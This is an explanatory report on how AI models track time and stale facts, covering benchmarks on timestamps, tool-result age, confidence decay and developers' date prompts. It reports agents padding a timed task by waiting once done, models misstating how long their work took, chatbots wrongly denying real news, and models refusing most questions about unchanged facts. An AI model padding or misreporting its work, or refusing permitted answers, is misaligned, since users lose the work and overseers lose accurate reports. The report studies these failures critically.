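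Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models. Without timestamps, most scored near 50% and the best scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. The gain was small partly because timestamps made most models call tools more often in both kinds of case. For example, if A rises from 40% to 60% while B rises from 30% to 45%, the rate only rises from 55% to 57.5%. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the pauses were similar, so they may have been using the number of messages as a rough guide to age.

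The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Stating the interval.** Adding a note such as "2 minutes passed" made no difference to most models and improved a few by 1–4%. Subtracting one timestamp from another therefore wasn't the main difficulty.
- **Prompting.** A general reminder to be aware of the time did almost nothing. A longer prompt explained, for instance, that a soil-moisture reading is still good after five minutes but not after four days. This helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini a good deal, and most others very little.
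- **Reasoning.** Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering barely helped. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp. The 1.7-billion-weight version often concluded that it could answer directly and then called the tool anyway, which accounted for 61% of its unnecessary calls.
- **Targeted training.** The researchers fine-tuned five small models on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Alignment rose greatly in all five.

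Training is the most promising of these. The researchers trained on 50 scenarios and tested on the other 26, so the models couldn't just repeat memorized decisions. However, some test scenarios closely resemble training ones, as ride-hailing resembles taxi dispatch. The largest model they trained had eight billion weights.

The benchmark measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about how quickly something changes. It is also weak evidence about the newest models, since those named in the results date from 2025 or earlier.

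### Plans that have expired

More recent models are better at finding out the time, but some still don't act on it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang et al., November 2026) tests what happens when a user returns to an old conversation. In one case, the user has booked a medical check-up for May 6, and the assistant's notes include instructions to fast beforehand. The user comes back on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening.

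The test used five models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, and synthetic conversations in Chinese. Four of the models show their reasoning. When the user's message didn't include the date, those four called a clock tool in 157 of 168 cases. When the message included the date, they called it in only 30 of 168, which suggests they could detect when the clock was needed.

In 342 of the 346 cases where the appointment had passed, the models noted this in their reasoning. Yet in 116 of those cases, the answer still treated the appointment as upcoming, for instance by telling the user to prepare for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B made nearly all of these errors, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made none.

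Su and colleagues then compared these answers with ones where the model received more information about the time.

| Information added | Matched cases | Treated as upcoming without it | Treated as upcoming with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| Clock reading already in the context | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| Both dates, and whether the event has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

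The last row seems to conflict with TicToc, where stating the interval hardly helped. The reason may be that "the appointment date has passed" gives the model the result of the comparison, while "2 minutes passed" leaves it to judge whether two minutes matters for the fact in question. The models and tasks also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

A longer absence didn't make the mistake less likely. With the clock reading already in the context, models treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. The researchers suspect that models read words such as "tonight" in old notes as referring to the day the user returns.

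Models could also make the opposite error and assume that an event had happened because its date had passed. When told that the date had passed, they used wording associated with a completed event in 102 of 189 answers, though this count overstates the error because it includes hedged wording. Still, a good answer leaves open whether the user went to the check-up, missed it or moved it, because the date alone can't establish which happened.

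Something the user says later can also make a memory outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning next week's commute should infer that the user has stopped cycling, even though they never said so. The researchers tested models on 400 such conflicts with three kinds of question: some asked directly whether the old fact still held, some wrongly assumed that it did, and some required the model to apply the change without a hint. The best model they evaluated got 55.2% right overall.

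An assistant with long-term memory has to handle both kinds of change. The broken leg is a reason to stop recommending the bicycle, but a year later the leg has probably healed. The assistant should then ask about it, which it can do only if the memory has a date.

### Giving a model elapsed time directly

ChronoState, from August 2026, tests a way of supplying the time without writing it in the context. Siavoshian and colleagues started with a small Qwen model and left its original weights unchanged. They converted the number of elapsed seconds into 31 numbers, made up of waves at 15 different time scales and a logarithm. Small added components used these numbers to adjust the model's internal values as it processed the text:

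h′ = h + α × (γ × h + β)

Here h is the model's internal value, γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α controls the size of the adjustment. Training started with α at zero, so the added channel had no effect at first. The researchers trained this channel and a small set of extra weights for choosing answers, together about 0.3% of the total weights.

The model then had to pick one of four actions in situations with a known rule. For example, if a stored result is valid for an hour, the model should reuse it after 30 minutes and refresh it after two hours.

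| Source of the elapsed time | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Hidden channel, correct time | 93% |
| Hidden channel set to zero | 55% |
| Hidden channel, time from another example | 33% |
| Text, with training on text timestamps | 99% |
| Text, without any added training | 37% |
| None, without any added training | 37% |

The third row is the best evidence that the model used the hidden time. When the wrong time implied a different action and that action was among the four choices, the model picked it in about 90% of cases. The channel can therefore influence decisions, but it doesn't give the model a sense of time, because an outside clock still supplies the number and the model will act on it even when it's wrong.

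Text timestamps worked better after training but did nothing for the untrained model. The method also generalized poorly to one type of problem, waiting for a usage quota to reset, where the model scored 51%. The model had seen this type only in combination with others. The researchers recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, and a fixed rule answers every question in their benchmark correctly.

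*TIME* (Das, 2026) taught Qwen3 models to read timestamps in dialogue. The training conversations represented silence with "ticks", turns that have a timestamp but no message. The training also taught the models to reason in short bursts when something changed, such as when the user returned after a long gap. The last stage used only 128 conversations, chosen by hand to be as varied as possible.

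Das tested the models on 77 short dialogues, ten times each, with features such as long gaps, impossible dates and time zone changes. The smallest model's score rose from 30% with its usual reasoning to 53%, and the largest model's rose from 37% to 65%. The largest model's reasoning also fell from 911 tokens per answer to about 84.

This shows that training can make timestamps more useful, but not how much of the gain came from the time-tagged dialogues, because the training also changed how the models reason. As a partial indication, the largest model scored 42% after learning the format and 57% after the stage that introduced time gaps. Das designed both the training and the test, and another language model graded the answers.

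### Timing the agent's own work

An agent working for hours also has to track its own time. Garikaparthi asked four models how long they would take on 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Estimates made after the work was done were also inaccurate. GPT-4o said it had spent 42 seconds on tasks that took 8, and in a separate test with tools it claimed 30 seconds for work that took ten minutes.

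*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) studied the same question with much stronger agents on 222 tasks. It tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each in its developer's coding software. An error factor of 2 in the table means a typical estimate was twice or half the true time.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
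| Error factor when forecasting | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Error factor afterward, without time cues | about 2.6 | 5.4 | about 2.6 |
| Runs within 5% of a requested duration | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

For the second row, the researchers asked the agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With the full record of its work, Sol's error factor was 1.07. It rose to 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and other signs of time, though they also removed the agents' reasoning, which may have contributed to the increase. Still, the agents' good estimates seem to come from clock readings in their records, which several agents searched for.

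An agent should read the clock before it starts work. When the researchers asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a hard question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time. It then counted elapsed time from that reading and answered after 15 minutes.

An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait. A user who wants an answer within an hour may not mind the waiting, but one who wants an hour of improvements probably will.

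Some tasks also require actions at particular moments. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents in a simulated home that keeps changing while they think. Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex with Astra or Sol did so in 8.

### A rule for reusing tool results

These results suggest that an agent should subtract the timestamp on a tool result from the current time and compare that age with how quickly the fact changes. It should write down the conclusion, such as "this price is too old to use", since the models in the check-up test did best when the context stated the comparison explicitly. The agent should measure the age from the tool result, not from the last message. If it looked up a price at 10:00 and the user then chatted about other things until 10:20, the price is 20 minutes old even though the last message was recent.

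Let p be the probability that the fact has changed enough to matter, S the cost of giving a stale answer and C the cost of checking. The agent should check again when

p × S > C

If a stale answer is 100 times as costly as a check, the agent should check once p exceeds 1%. (The rates of change for facts learned in training need separate treatment, because those facts are usually much older.)

Suppose an agent finds that a share costs $50, and the user then asks what 200 shares would cost. The user cares about differences of more than 5 cents a share. If the price typically moves by $1 over a trading day of 390 minutes, and its movements are random and bell-shaped, the typical movement after t minutes is

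$1 × √(t/390)

After three seconds, the typical price change is about 1 cent, and the chance of a change of more than 5 cents is about 0.001%. After three minutes, the typical change is almost 9 cents, and the chance of exceeding 5 cents is 57%. The agent can reuse the price after three seconds but should check again after three minutes. With these figures, the chance reaches 1% after about nine seconds, but real prices can jump on news, so the safe limit is somewhat shorter.

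How long a fact stays usable depends on the question as well as the fact. If the user only wants to know whether a share costs more than $20, a price from an hour ago will usually do. Only trading time counts toward a price's age, so Friday's official closing price is still the latest one on Sunday.

A published rule changes much more slowly. Suppose an agent looks up the 2027 US federal income tax brackets on 10 March 2027, and there is a 2% chance that Congress changes them in any three-month period. If the user asks about them three days later, the chance that they have changed is only about 0.07%, so the agent should reuse the result. The chance reaches 1% after about six weeks, when another check becomes worthwhile.

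However, rules often change on scheduled dates, so even a recent result can be out of date. If the agent looked up the brackets on 30 December 2026 and the user asks on 2 January 2027 about their January pay, the result is again three days old, but a new tax year has begun. The agent should check whether a scheduled change falls between the lookup and the question. If the user is instead filling in a tax return for 2026, the December result is still the right one.

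The rule applies to looking things up. If an agent booked a flight yesterday and the user asks for the same flight again, the agent should check whether the booking still exists before making another.

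## How the age of the data should change confidence in facts

To judge whether a fact from training is still true, a model has to combine an uncertain estimate of the fact's age with an estimate of how often facts of that kind change. The age is uncertain because a fact from training usually has no timestamp, and the model may not know the current date either. An agent that looked up a share price, by contrast, can calculate the price's age from two timestamps.

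### The chance that a fact is still true

Suppose a fact changes r times a year on average, and a change is equally likely at any moment. Divide a gap of g years into n equal pieces. If n is large, the chance of a change in any one piece is about rg/n, so the chance of no change at all is (1 − rg/n)^n. As the pieces shrink, this approaches

P(still true after g years) = exp(−rg)

An office that changes hands every four years on average has a rate of 0.25 changes per year, so its holder has a 78% chance of lasting another year. If an AI company replaces its newest model every three months on average, the rate is 4 changes per year, and a model has less than a 2% chance of still being the newest after a year.

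A model that doesn't know the gap has to average over the gaps it considers possible:

P(still true) = sum of P(gap is g) × exp(−rg)

The table uses the three ranges of gaps from the worked estimate of the date, with each gap in a range equally likely.

| Staleness gap | Probability | Same office holder (r = 0.25) | Still the newest model (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | 50% | 83% | 5.9% |
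| 12 to 18 months | 30% | 73% | 0.8% |
| 18 to 24 months | 20% | 65% | 0.1% |
| Weighted average | | 76% | 3% |

Putting the mean gap of 13.2 months into the formula, instead of averaging over the gaps, works for the office but not for the newest model. For that model it gives 1.2%, less than half the correct figure, because nearly all of the model's chance comes from the shortest gaps.

The rate matters as much as the gap because the formula multiplies them. If the office actually changes hands every two years, the 76% falls to 59%. Adding a year to every gap would also lower it to 59%.

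The model may also have been wrong about the fact in the first place, so there are two factors:

confidence now = P(right when the data ended) × P(still true)

If a model is 90% sure who held an office at the end of its data, and there is a 76% chance that the holder has not changed since, it should be about 68% confident (0.9 × 0.76) that the same person holds the office now. This ignores the small chance that a former holder has returned. The model should measure the elapsed time from its effective cutoff for the subject.

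### Fixed terms and scheduled events

If coaches leave at a constant rate, one hired last week is as likely to leave this year as one hired ten years ago. That simplification is tolerable for coaches, but it fails badly for facts that change on a schedule.

Paris hosted the Summer Olympics in 2024, and the next Summer Games are in July 2028. The model in the example is in service from April 2026 to September 2027, so it should be almost certain throughout that Paris is still the most recent host. If someone is still using it in August 2028, it should be almost certain that the answer has changed. The formula with a rate of 0.25 would again give 76%, because the host changes every four years, but it doesn't account for the schedule.

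Many facts can change both by surprise and on schedule. The model can then multiply the two chances:

P(still true) = exp(−rg) × P(no change at any scheduled event in the gap)

Suppose a US state elects a governor in November 2026, the winner takes office at the start of January 2027, and the current governor has an even chance of staying. The example model assigns a 35% probability to the year being 2027, so, leaving aside deaths and resignations, it should be 65% + (35% × 0.5) = 82.5% confident that the governor in its training data is still in office. If the context showed that it was December 2026, the model could be nearly certain, but if it showed February 2027, the model's confidence should fall to 50%.

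### Training on dated text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a language model can learn from its training text which facts are likely to change. They trained versions of Google's T5 model on news articles from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained with the year of publication at the start of each text, as in "year: 2014", and another without it.

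The researchers then asked about facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. No version could predict the changes of 2019 and 2020, but the version trained with dates was better at answering correctly when a fact hadn't changed. The undated version tended to name whoever had been most prominent over the whole period. For 2019 it named Janet Yellen as chair of the US Federal Reserve, although Jerome Powell had taken over in 2018.

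Next, the researchers took answers that were correct for 2018 and advanced the year in the question one year at a time to 2029. Every version became less confident in the old answer. The dated version lost confidence faster when the answer had changed between 2010 and 2020 than when it had stayed the same, so it had learned something like a rate of change.

A smaller test used 86 handwritten questions about places, sorted by whether the answer should change often, rarely or never. The host city of the NBA All-Star Game changes often, for example, while the location of the Space Needle should never change. The researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one answer and high when the probability is spread over many. A T5 model without the news training stayed equally confident on every kind of question. Both news-trained versions became less confident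 in later years, most of all about answers that change often. The dated version held steady on the other two groups until 2022, after which it became less confident even about answers that should never change.

Nobody knew the true answers for those years, so the test could show only that the doubts came in a sensible order. Some of the late doubt may also be reasonable, because the "never" group included music festivals such as Lollapalooza, which could move.

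### Predicting how long a fact lasts

Zhang and Choi (2023) applied the two-factor calculation in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*. They trained a small separate model on facts with known start dates to predict how long a fact stays true. They then multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by the predicted chance that the fact would stay true through the gap between the training data and the question.

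The test had 322 questions. Systems trained on 2018 answers were scored against 2021 answers. In those three years, 157 of the answers had changed, a rate of about 0.22 a year, close to that of the office in the example. One system, T5, answered from memory, while the other, DPR, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The accuracy of both fell by more than half, from 36.0% to 17.4% for T5 and from 37.9% to 17.1% for DPR.

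To measure calibration, Zhang and Choi sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.265 means confidence and accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points on average.

| Adjustment to confidence | Error, T5 | Error, DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
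| One predicted duration per fact | 0.185 | 0.268 |
| Probabilities for a range of durations | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero for every answer that had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Reducing confidence equally for every answer achieved about two-thirds of the best method's gain for T5 and almost nine-tenths for DPR. Adjusting confidence for each fact separately helped further, but only if the method used a distribution over how long the fact would stay true. A single predicted duration left confidence unchanged until the predicted date and then cut it to zero.

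The predictions also helped decide when to search. T5 got 20.5% of the questions right when it handed over to an up-to-date search only if the fact had at least an even chance of having changed. It searched for 46% of questions under this rule. Searching every time gave 19.6%. These systems are weak by current standards, and the study covers only one three-year gap. It also ignores how long a fact had already been true in 2018, which makes no difference if facts change at a constant rate but matters a lot for facts about the Olympics, which change on a schedule.

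Later work applies the same idea to databases of dated facts. *HALO* (2025) predicts a half-life for each fact and filters out facts whose validity has dropped too low. The half-life is the time it takes for a fact's validity to fall by half. If the rate r is constant, the half-life is ln 2 divided by r, which gives 2.8 years for the office and about two months for the newest model.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives a medical example of the error caused by discounting every fact for age at the same rate. A patient's record contains a genetic mutation found 160 days ago and blood pressure readings about 100 days old. If every entry loses freshness on the same 90-day scale, the mutation scores 0.17 and the readings score 0.31, so a search ranks the outdated readings above a permanent fact. With a separate time scale for each type of fact, the mutation ranks second and the readings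 score zero.

### Confidence after the data end

A model might not need such a formula if it were already less confident in its stale answers than in its correct ones. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, using six open-weight models with training data ending between September 2022 and June 2024. They asked 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and compared the models' answers with dated records.

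Stale answers had lower confidence than correct ones on average, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. A filter meant to catch uncertain answers missed 55% of the stale ones, and 31% of the stale answers had higher confidence than the typical correct answer. The model's confidence mostly reflects how well it memorized a fact, so it can still name a famous prime minister with high confidence after that person has lost an election.

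The researchers also trained a simple detector on the models' internal activations. It separated changed facts from unchanged ones with a score between 0.83 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged 0.57 at best. The detector probably picked up how changeable a fact is, or that a question concerned a year beyond the model's data. It can't have detected the changes themselves, because they happened after the models were trained. Either signal would help estimate whether a fact is still true, but the models don't seem to use it. When the researchers removed the signal from three of the models, fewer than 10% of the answers changed.

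*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) measured calibration on new events instead of old facts. The test has 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. All the questions were settled after 1 October 2025. Five models got between 64% and 69% right. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.120, and GPT-5.2 had the highest, at 0.395.

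The second figure is probably too high. The prompt called for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", even if the model had answered "no". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. Those numbers can't all have been its confidence in "yes", because the correct answer was "yes" for only 40% of the questions and it got 65% right. It seems to have reported confidence in its own answer, so the scoring counted a confident, correct "no" as a serious mistake. The other models may have done this to a lesser extent. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, since by another of Nel's counts 27.7% of its answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong.

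Nel gives October 2025, the month the questions began to resolve, as the training cutoff of both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, so these two models may have learned some of the outcomes in training.

The questions span only 46 days, so they can't show how calibration changes as a model ages. Zhu and colleagues followed models for longer and found that the models' predictions of events became less accurate after release. Newer versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT started out more accurate but declined faster. If the models' confidence stayed the same, their calibration must have worsened too, but Zhu and colleagues measured only accuracy.

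### Old facts given as current

A stale answer is easiest to miss when the question doesn't mention time. *LLMLagBench* describes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B was asked whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. Its answer relied on older, less protective US thresholds and gave no sign that they might be out of date. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, after the model's training data ended. A user would have had no reason to add "as of today" to a question about safety.

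In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on five questions about recent news and products. ChatGPT got all five right, Gemini four and Claude two. Claude named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest phone, although Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro. All three correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup.

One journalist asked each question once, so the scores can't rank the chatbots. The article also gives the Claude version as 4.6, which was several releases old by then, and doesn't give the versions of the other two. The individual mistakes are more informative. When asked for the newest flagship Claude model, Claude named Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, months after the 4.6 models' training data end. The name must have come from a search or from elsewhere in the context. Claude therefore had newer information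 but still gave an outdated answer, perhaps because it found a page from the summer and treated it as current.

The survival formula also applies to that page. If a company replaces its newest model four times a year, a two-month-old page has a 51% chance of naming the current one. For the iPhone question, knowing the date is enough, since Apple usually announces new iPhones in September.

### Denying the capture of Maduro

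The chatbots that denied Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026 made a different mistake by rejecting a new event because they had no record of it. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT told WIRED any confusion might come from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. The Spanish regional newspaper Levante-EMV reports in *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) that when users showed ChatGPT screenshots of the news, it told them the screenshots were fake.

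The search service Perplexity gave WIRED a reply that contained both mistakes. It said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was old information. It also said that no invasion had taken place and that claims of one probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. CJR calls the reply technically accurate because of the date, but the date covers only Maduro's presidency, and the denial of an invasion was undated and false.

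Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can lead it to use less computing power on an answer. If so, the system used less computing power because the news was surprising, even though a search is most useful when news is surprising.

Accounts differ on how long ChatGPT's denials lasted. Marcus got a correct answer within a couple of hours and assumed that OpenAI had fixed the problem by hand. Levante-EMV describes denials through much of the day. CJR's explanation, that the system is inconsistent about when it searches, fits these differences between users better than a single fix for everyone does, though both may have played a part.

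### What a missing record is worth

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for a missing record is

P(no record given that it happened) / P(no record given that it didn't)

If a reported event, such as Maduro's capture, falls after the end of the training data, the probability that the data has no record of it is 1 whether or not it happened, so the missing record is no evidence against it.

If an event has no stated date, a missing record is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Suppose a user mentions a merger of two companies, and the model would give it a 50% chance before checking for a record. If the merger happened, there is a 60% chance that it came after the training data ended and a 40% chance that it came before. The model would have a record of an earlier merger 95% of the time, so the chance of having no record of a real merger is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.05) = 62%. The missing record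 therefore lowers the odds from 1 to 0.62 and the probability from 50% to 38%. A missing record is strong evidence only for events that would have happened well before the end of the data and been prominent enough to leave many traces.

The user's question is also evidence of what has happened since training. A model with data to September 2024 might give a 1% chance that United States forces have captured Maduro in the fifteen months since. Allowing for rumors, fiction and tests, people are perhaps 50 times more likely to ask about his capture if it has happened than if it hasn't. The question then raises the odds from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of 34%. That is too low to state the capture as fact but far too high to deny it, and a search would settle the question.

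Until then, the model should estimate the old fact and the new event separately. Before the question arrived, it could reasonably have been about 90% confident that Maduro was still president, since he had held the office since 2013. After the question, it could no longer be that confident, because the claim that he is still president and the claim that the new event happened can hardly both be true.

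### Believing whatever the context contains

A model that accepted every report would be just as badly calibrated. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models questions about real events with a short passage in the style of a news story. Some passages supported the right answer and others a false one. The ordinary prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge and to give the answer they believed.

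Six models were shown passages containing false answers to 1,802 questions about events after their cutoffs, and they adopted the false answer between 72% and 94% of the time. GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers and gave the right answer for 86.9% of the true passages, so its acceptance of a passage was almost no evidence that the passage was true. For older events, which it could often remember, it adopted only 42.7% of the false answers. This is the right pattern, because a model can use its memory to reject a false report only if it remembers the event. But three of the other models adopted about 80% of the false answers even for older events.

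Zhang and Stadie's models seemed to have the opposite fault, since they flagged nearly half of genuine recent news as fabricated. The difference probably arises because models tend to reject a passage when asked whether it is fake, but accept it when asked to answer a question from it. Neither approach separates true reports from false ones.

Telling models to check a passage's reliability doesn't solve this. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told models to do so and then either answer from the passage or decline. For recent events, the prompt reduced the share of false answers Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted from 71.6% to 60.9%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%. Of the 247 false answers the model stopped giving, 243 became refusals and four became correct answers. On the older events, the same prompt made all five models tested adopt more false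 answers, because it gave the passage priority over what they had learned in training.

The models had only one passage and couldn't search, and a person in that position might well believe the passage too. But a person could still answer "according to this article" instead of presenting the claim as established. A model with a search tool can look for a second source that doesn't depend on the first.

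### Doubting what has not changed

A model can avoid both stale answers and false denials by refusing to answer, but then it withholds many facts that are still true. When Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4, it declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed since 2018 and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. Answers had changed for about 49% of all the questions and about 53% of the ones GPT-4 declined, so a refusal gave the user almost no information about whether a fact was out of date.

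Later models differ widely in how often they refuse. In *LLMLagBench*, refusal rates after the last drop in accuracy ranged from about 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusing is reasonable there because the questions concern events that the models had almost no chance of knowing about. It does harm when a question only sounds recent, as with the recurring events that van Adrichem and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models about.

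Adding a warning to every answer has a similar problem. If "this may be out of date" appears under both the boiling point of water and the name of a chief executive, users can't tell which answer to check, and they will probably stop reading the warning. Stating the date of the information is more useful. "She was the chief executive in September 2025" stays true whatever happens later, so the model can be as confident in it as in its memory, which is 90% in the earlier example instead of 69%. The user can then judge whether a year-old answer is good enough.

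The rule for rechecking a tool result also applies to deciding whether to search, with the survival formula giving the chance that the fact has changed. The office has a 24% chance of having a new holder, so a search is worthwhile if a stale answer would be more than about four times as bad as the burden of searching. For the question of which model is newest, a stale answer has to be only slightly worse than that burden. A country that moves its capital once in a thousand years has a rate of 0.001, and an AI system should look up its capital only if a mistake would be about 900 times as bad as the burden of searching.

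## What developers tell and train models to do

Developers of most assistants write a few lines about the date into the context, so the model doesn't have to estimate it from nothing. Those lines can give the date, tell the model to trust it over its own impression, or tell the model how to discuss events after its training cutoff. Developers can also train a model to expect to be in use for a long time, which matters most when nobody supplies a date.

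### Anthropic's paragraph on the cutoff

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a documentation page, contains the English system prompt that the company's apps used from 9 November 2026. A short paragraph near the end of the prompt gives the reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026 and includes a field that the software fills with the current date and time. It instructs Claude to answer as a very well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date.

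The model therefore has both dates and only needs to subtract them to find the age of its reliable knowledge, which was a little over five months on 9 November. The comparison also gives the stated date priority, since the other person is living on that date and the model's knowledge is older. That seems sensible, but Gemini 3 treated correct dates in its prompts as doubtful, so supplying a date doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

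In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same stated cutoff but different rules for what to tell users about later events.

| | Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Opus 5 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reliable cutoff | End of January 2025 | End of January 2025 | End of May 2026 |
| User mentions a later event | Neither agree nor deny | Search | Neither confirm nor deny without a search |
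| User asks who holds an office now | Give the last known name with a warning, and suggest turning on search | Search without asking permission | Give the last known name with a warning, and suggest search |

Anthropic also instructed Sonnet 4.5 to be especially careful to search for information about deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents, which would have covered the capture of Maduro. The Opus 5 rule looks weaker. But Anthropic publishes only one version of each current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, so outsiders can't compare the rules for chats with search turned on.

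A model can reasonably decline to confirm or deny a surprising report that it can't check. But if it did this with every claim, it would be too doubtful about scheduled events such as the Olympics. In Haiku 4.5's prompt, Anthropic told the model that it "can't know either way" about events after its training cutoff. For Opus 5, Anthropic changed this to "often can't know", which allows the model to be more confident about scheduled events.

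The 2025 prompts also gave a cutoff of January 2025, although both models had training data up to July. A model that followed the prompt literally would deny knowing about events in its training data, and if it assumed that the data ended in January, it would overestimate the staleness gap by six months. Anthropic has since made the two dates match for at least some models. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as both the cutoff and the end of the training data.

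Willison also points out that the date now appears only once, a few lines from the end of the prompt, and that this suits caching because everything before it stays the same. In the 2025 prompts, the date was in the second sentence.

The Opus 5 prompt doesn't give the model's release date, and it has no rule for conversations where the current date is missing. But it lists Claude Opus 5.5 among the available models, so even without the date, Opus 5 could work out that it had been in service long enough for a successor to appear.

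### Corrections to single facts

Anthropic also uses the prompt to correct specific outdated facts. The prompt for Claude 4.6 named Donald Trump as president because, according to Willison, the model would otherwise deny that he was. It had learned in training that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and it seems to have generalized this to 2024. Anthropic dropped the reminder in version 4.7, which has a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

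Opus 5's prompt has a similar correction for people with eating disorders. It sends them to a different helpline because the one the model might remember has permanently closed. The notice about the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models includes an explicit instruction to confirm that the suspension happened.

Such corrections help only with facts that someone at the company has noticed, and they can go stale themselves. In November 2026, the Opus 5 prompt still described the rerouting of some users' questions from Fable models to Opus 5 as "very recent", although Opus 5 had come out in July. Giving the date of the change would have kept the description accurate for longer. Anthropic does keep other parts of the prompt current. For example, between the versions of 30 October and 9 November, it replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the list of models.

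### OpenAI's ranking of instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source. In the October 2025 edition, the document's own root rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, then developers' instructions, then users'. Instructions in tool results and quoted text have no authority. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this order essentially unchanged in the October 2026 revision.

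Such a ranking doesn't suit dates well, because a date is usually a statement of fact rather than an instruction. A clock tool has no authority to give the model instructions, but its reading may be more accurate than a date someone typed into a higher-ranking message. A model should use authority to decide which instructions to follow, but it should judge a date by how reliable its source is.

In February 2026, a developer was testing an agent on saved search results and needed it to treat 6 February as today, according to *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI's servers had added another date to the prompt. GPT-5.2 used the developer's date, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February with high confidence and cited the system message.

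GPT-5.2's answer seems right. The developer had asked the models to behave as though it were 6 February, which a model can do while knowing that it was really the 12th. Another user in that thread posted what they said was OpenAI's added message, which tells the model to follow its defaults unless a developer or user explicitly overrides them. If that instruction applies to the date as well as to formatting and tone, OpenAI's wording supports GPT-5.2's answer.

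The server can also supply a wrong cutoff. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 received the correct date but a cutoff of June 2024, and then would not reliably state later facts. Another user got news up to June 2025 from the same model without a web search. If both reports are right, the wrong cutoff kept the model from reliably using up to a year of its knowledge. Conversely, Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered a question correctly once the prompt gave a later cutoff.

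GPT-5.5 also gave June 2024 as its cutoff, while OpenAI lists 1 December 2025. The model's answer led one user to suspect, in the thread *Stealth Model Swap?*, that OpenAI had secretly substituted an older model. The difference could also come from a leftover line in the prompt or a bad guess by the model, and the thread doesn't establish the cause.

The 2025 Model Spec also tells models to consider cues such as the time between messages when it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject. But its list of message fields (source, recipient, content, settings and whether the turn is over) doesn't include the time a message was sent, so a model can follow this advice only if the software writes the times into the text. ChatGPT may also cut older parts of a long conversation, which could remove the only date in it.

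OpenAI added more guidance on uncertainty in August 2026. It clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The rule on premises matters because a true statement about last month can look unsupported to a model whose training data ended a year ago. In the October revision, OpenAI asks models to be open about what they know and don't know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

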